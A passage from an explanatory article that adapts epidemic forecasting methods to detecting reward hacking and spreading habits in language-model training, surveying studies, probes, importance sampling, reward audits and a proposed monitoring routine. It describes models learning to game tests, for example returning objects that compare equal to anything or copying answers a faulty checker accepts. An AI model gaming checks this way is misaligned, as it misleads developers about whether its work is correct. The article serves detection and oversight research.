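| Critical slowing down | A long, regular series under slowly changing conditions | In theory, before R reaches 1 |
| Questions about a cheat | Examples of the cheat | Before the model cheats often |
| Importance sampling | Examples of the cheat and the model's word probabilities | Before ordinary samples contain the cheat |
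| Internal activity | Examples of the cheat and access to the model's internals | Before the model cheats often, if a detector from an earlier run still works |
| Comparison of two models | Both models' answers to the same prompts | When the answers differ measurably |
| Reward audit | Rollouts and their scores | Before the behaviour has grown |

### Competition between variants

The standard model of variant shares gives each variant v a starting level α and a growth rate δ:

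share of v at time t = e^(α_v + δ_v × t) / (the same expression added up over all variants)

Dividing one share by another cancels the sum, so the logarithm of their ratio follows a straight line. With only two variants, this ratio is the odds. A variant's *growth advantage* is the factor by which the odds grow in one generation of infection. A variant with a 10% share and a growth advantage of 1.5 has a 14.3% share one generation later.

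Outputs compete in much the same way. Each response either shows the habit or doesn't, so the share with the habit can grow only as the share without it shrinks, and there is no equivalent of a pool of uninfected people that runs out. If a model trains only on its predecessor's filtered outputs and copies them faithfully, the growth advantage equals the selection ratio. The resemblance is weaker when training also includes fresh human text, which pulls the habit's share back towards its level in human writing.

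In *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024) reconstructed the data available on 24 dates in 2022 in eight countries, then forecast each variant's share 30 days ahead. Across countries, the model's median error ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points and its mean error from 5.8 to 12.0, so most forecasts were close but a few were far off. Assuming that shares would stay at their latest level gave mean errors of 13 to 39 points.

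The forecasts were least reliable early on, when a warning would have been most useful. The estimated growth advantage often changed sharply in a variant's first one to three weeks. In the countries that sequenced the most samples, the 95% ranges contained the later value less than half the time. The model also can't predict new mutations, just as a trend in log-odds can't predict a new reward.

MacArthur and colleagues saw the same weakness in early 2025, when models forecast the variant 25A less accurately while it was new. The data available on 19 February showed its share outside California jumping from under 25% to 50% in a week, but the complete data later showed a gradual rise. The pooled national baseline that performed well in that project was also a logistic model of this kind.

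A variant can gain share by declining more slowly than other variants. Figgins and Bedford (2026), in *Inferring variant-specific effective reproduction numbers from combined case and sequencing data*, therefore combined variant shares with case counts to estimate a separate R for each variant. They found that Delta was already growing rapidly across US states in May 2021, before the growth was visible in total case counts.

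A developer who counts all cheating together could miss a new cheat in the same way. Suppose an old cheat declines by 30% per model, from 100 cases to 70 and then 49, while a new one doubles from 2 to 4 and then 8. The total falls from 102 to 74 and then 57, and will fall once more before it rises.

### Critical slowing down

Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point. An epidemic that depends on imported cases recovers more slowly as R rises towards 1. If travellers bring in 100 extra cases, the excess after three generations is about 12 when R is 0.5 and about 73 when R is 0.9. Because disturbances last longer, successive counts resemble each other more (higher autocorrelation) and stray further from their average (higher variance). A rise in either could in principle give warning before R reaches 1.

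*The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies of this idea, more than half of which used only simulated data. All but one found significant signs of slowing down, but the reported sensitivity ranged from 3% to 100%, and only one study gave a false-positive rate. In a study of whooping cough, the indicators gave warning in nearly all of the 37 US states that had an outbreak, but also in 30–50% of the 12 states that didn't.

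Early warning indicators gave mixed results for COVID-19. *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021) found that a combination of indicators could predict rises in cases across 24 countries, but more reliably for some waves than for others. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2022) tested ten indicators in each of 27 European countries. No more than three rose significantly in any country, and none did in 11 countries, even though the measurements continued until after R had passed 1. Most indicators tended to fall. In simulations, this happened when R began to climb before case numbers had settled after the first wave, because the indicators still reflected that wave's decline.

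Training rarely meets the conditions for this method. A developer has only a few releases to compare and may change a reward suddenly. A reinforcement learning run has many more steps, but if its reward favours a habit from the start, there may be no tipping point to approach.

The idea may work better as an experiment in which a developer adds examples of a habit to a small model's training data and measures how much of the excess remains in the next generation. The owl experiment was similar, and the implanted preference faded by about 10% per generation. Repeating such a test whenever the training recipe changes might show R approaching 1, but no published study appears to have used it as a warning.

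### Questions about a loophole

A model may be able to explain a cheat long before it cheats that way often. Beigi and colleagues tested whether this ability predicts later hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems, rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests, and kept a complete set for measurement. Three kinds of cheat could pass the incomplete tests, including returning an object that counts as equal to anything.

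At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of cheating solutions. For each one, they asked the model whether the solution was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and what mechanism would make it pass. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score (short for "proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation") is the share of cheats for which all three answers scored at least 4.

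The PRIME score passed 0.35 at about step 124, about 40 steps before the hacking rate rose above 25% and stayed there. The score also predicted later hacking among checkpoints with similar current hacking rates. The table shows the average hacking rate 20 steps later.

| Hacking rate now | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
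| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints that rarely cheated but had a high score later cheated more than those that already cheated in 15–30% of rollouts but had a low score.

The share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked near step 100 and then fell, while the share that passed the incomplete tests kept rising. A developer with a complete set of tests might have noticed this widening gap, a simpler signal than the PRIME score, at about the time the score reached 0.35. Beigi and colleagues chose the 0.35 threshold to describe the curves, so it still needs testing on new runs.

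A high score also doesn't mean a model will cheat. When an accurate reward suppressed hacking, the score stayed at about 0.73. The score seems to measure whether the model could exploit a faulty reward. Today's strongest models can probably explain such cheats before this training begins, in which case their scores would start high and have little room to rise.

### Estimating the rate of very rare cheats

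Ordinary sampling is inefficient when a cheat appears once in a million responses. *Importance sampling* makes the rare event more common, then corrects for having done so. EleutherAI applied it in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on cheating solutions.
2. Take the opening words of the copy's reasoning and let the original model continue from them.
3. Count the resulting cheats, but weight each one by how likely the original model was to write that opening, relative to the copy.

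If the original model would write a particular opening once in a million attempts and the copy would write it once in a hundred, each cheat that follows that opening counts as one ten-thousandth of a cheat.

The early estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. The method assumes that a model reasons about cheating before it cheats, but at another early checkpoint, 35 of 56 cheats followed reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass", and these cheats looked more like accidents.

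The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size, and it produced the successful forecasts in EleutherAI's easy test of which cheats would become common. The source of the openings also mattered, because when a different language model wrote them on request, the predictions were no better than chance.

### Internal activity

A developer can also look for signs of cheating in a model's internal activity instead of relying on what the model writes. In the PRIME study, the internal signal for reasoning about exploits appeared at about step 96, compared with step 103 when the researchers asked questions. But the researchers built the detector from the checkpoint at step 200, when hacking was already common. A detector could have given the warning at step 96 only if it had been built from an earlier run and still worked on the new one.

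Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector from models fine-tuned entirely on ordinary examples or entirely on cheating ones, then tested it on other models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements, its F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity, with a maximum of 1) ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. The detector works within a single response, so a developer would still have to track its results across checkpoints. For AI agents, *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* concludes that internal activity alone is not enough.

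Checking a model's output can sometimes detect cheating as well as monitoring its internal activity. The 2026 post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small model that learned to copy a wrong answer from its prompt because a faulty checker accepted it. A detector trained on the model's internal activity was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.998, but checking whether the model's answer matched the one in the prompt caught every case. Before the model began to write, the detector's AUROC was 0.565, close to chance. This was one run on a toy task, and a subtler cheat might be harder to see in the text.

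### Finding behaviours nobody has named

Growth estimates and detectors of known cheats both require someone to define the behaviour first. OpenAI counted "goblin" in November 2025 because a researcher had asked for it. Epidemiologists have a milder version of this problem. The project that MacArthur and colleagues evaluated requested forecasts for a variant only after it reached 1% of recent sequences, and 25A wasn't included until 5 February 2025.

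One method is to give the old and new models the same prompts and have a program count every word and short phrase in their answers. Ranking these by the lower end of the 95% range for their growth factor, rather than by the growth factor itself, keeps very rare words from filling the top of the list. For example, a word that rises from 1 mention to 6 has grown sixfold, but its range runs from 0.7 to 50. It would rank below a word that rises from 100 mentions to 275, which is only 2.75-fold growth but has a range of 2.2 to 3.5.

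Word counts are less likely to reveal flattery or cheating. To find these, a language model could read batches of answers from both models and propose differences, such as "the new model compliments users more often". A separate judge that doesn't know which model wrote which answer could then check each proposal on fresh answers. Some proposals would pass by chance, so every one that passed would need another check.

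Someone also has to read the examples, because a suspicious word may turn out to have mostly legitimate uses, as "frog" did.

### Auditing what a reward favours

A reward audit can identify rare habits that are likely to grow. OpenAI's audit started from two known words, but a developer could run the same comparison for every word that appears in only some rollouts of a task. The comparison subtracts the average reward without the word from the average reward with it. If the reward is higher with a rare word on most tasks, that word is a candidate for growth. The calculation takes little compute because the rollouts and scores already exist.

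A higher average reward may be due to the word "goblin" itself or to a playful style. The word can spread in either case, so the distinction matters more for the remedy than for the warning. To tell which it is, a developer could replace "goblin" with a neutral word and score the answer again.

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma) presents a general test for proxy gaming. The test changes features that shouldn't affect a score, such as formatting, and checks whether the score moves. On 1,200 language model outputs that people had labelled, it caught 79% of the cases of gaming, and 74% of its flags were correct. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists other features worth testing, including length, flattery and exaggerated politeness.

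Another check is to score the same outputs with a stronger judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, large gains under weak judges did not carry over to stronger ones, and exploitation of the weak judges grew during training. But stronger judges did not prevent hacking when the scoring rubric left out important kinds of failure.

### A monitoring routine

These methods could fit together as follows:

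1. **Fix the prompts.** Take one turn from each of many real conversations and use the same set for every model. Keep a second set for retesting.
2. **Divide them into strata.** Separate the answers by personality, product and type of task.
3. **Count and compare.** Count the behaviours already on the list, then search for new differences between the latest model and its predecessor. Retest the largest ones on the second set of prompts.
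4. **Calculate growth.** For each stratum, report both prevalences and the change in log-odds with its range. Compare that change with how much ordinary features shifted between earlier releases.
5. **Audit the rewards.** For anything unusual, compare the scores of rollouts with and without the behaviour, then edit some answers and score them again.
6. **Search the data.** Look for the behaviour in the next model's training data, and record which model, instructions and filter produced each example.
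7. **Decide before the next training run starts.** If the cause is still unclear, train small versions of the successor with and without the old model's outputs.

To detect cheating, a developer should also keep a complete set of tests that is never used as a reward, and ask each checkpoint about known loopholes. If the loophole is known in advance, the developer can use SimHack to compare training recipes before the run.

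Some of these steps have worked separately. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of most large changes in GPT-5.4's behaviour, and comparing rollouts led OpenAI to the Nerdy reward. No published study appears to have tested the whole routine, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The search for unnamed differences is especially uncertain because it might mostly find harmless ones. Growth between two releases also may not predict growth in the third.

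The goblin example shows why the second step matters. Suppose, as before, that the logarithms of ordinary words' growth factors have a standard deviation of 0.5 between releases. In PC Gamer's figures for GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, goblin mentions grew 1.64-fold in the default personality, a change of 0.49 on the log scale. About one in six ordinary words would grow at least that much. In the Nerdy personality, goblin mentions grew about fortyfold, a log change of 3.7, or more than seven standard deviations. With enough responses from each personality, "goblin" would have been at or near the top of the Nerdy list even if nobody had thought to look for it.
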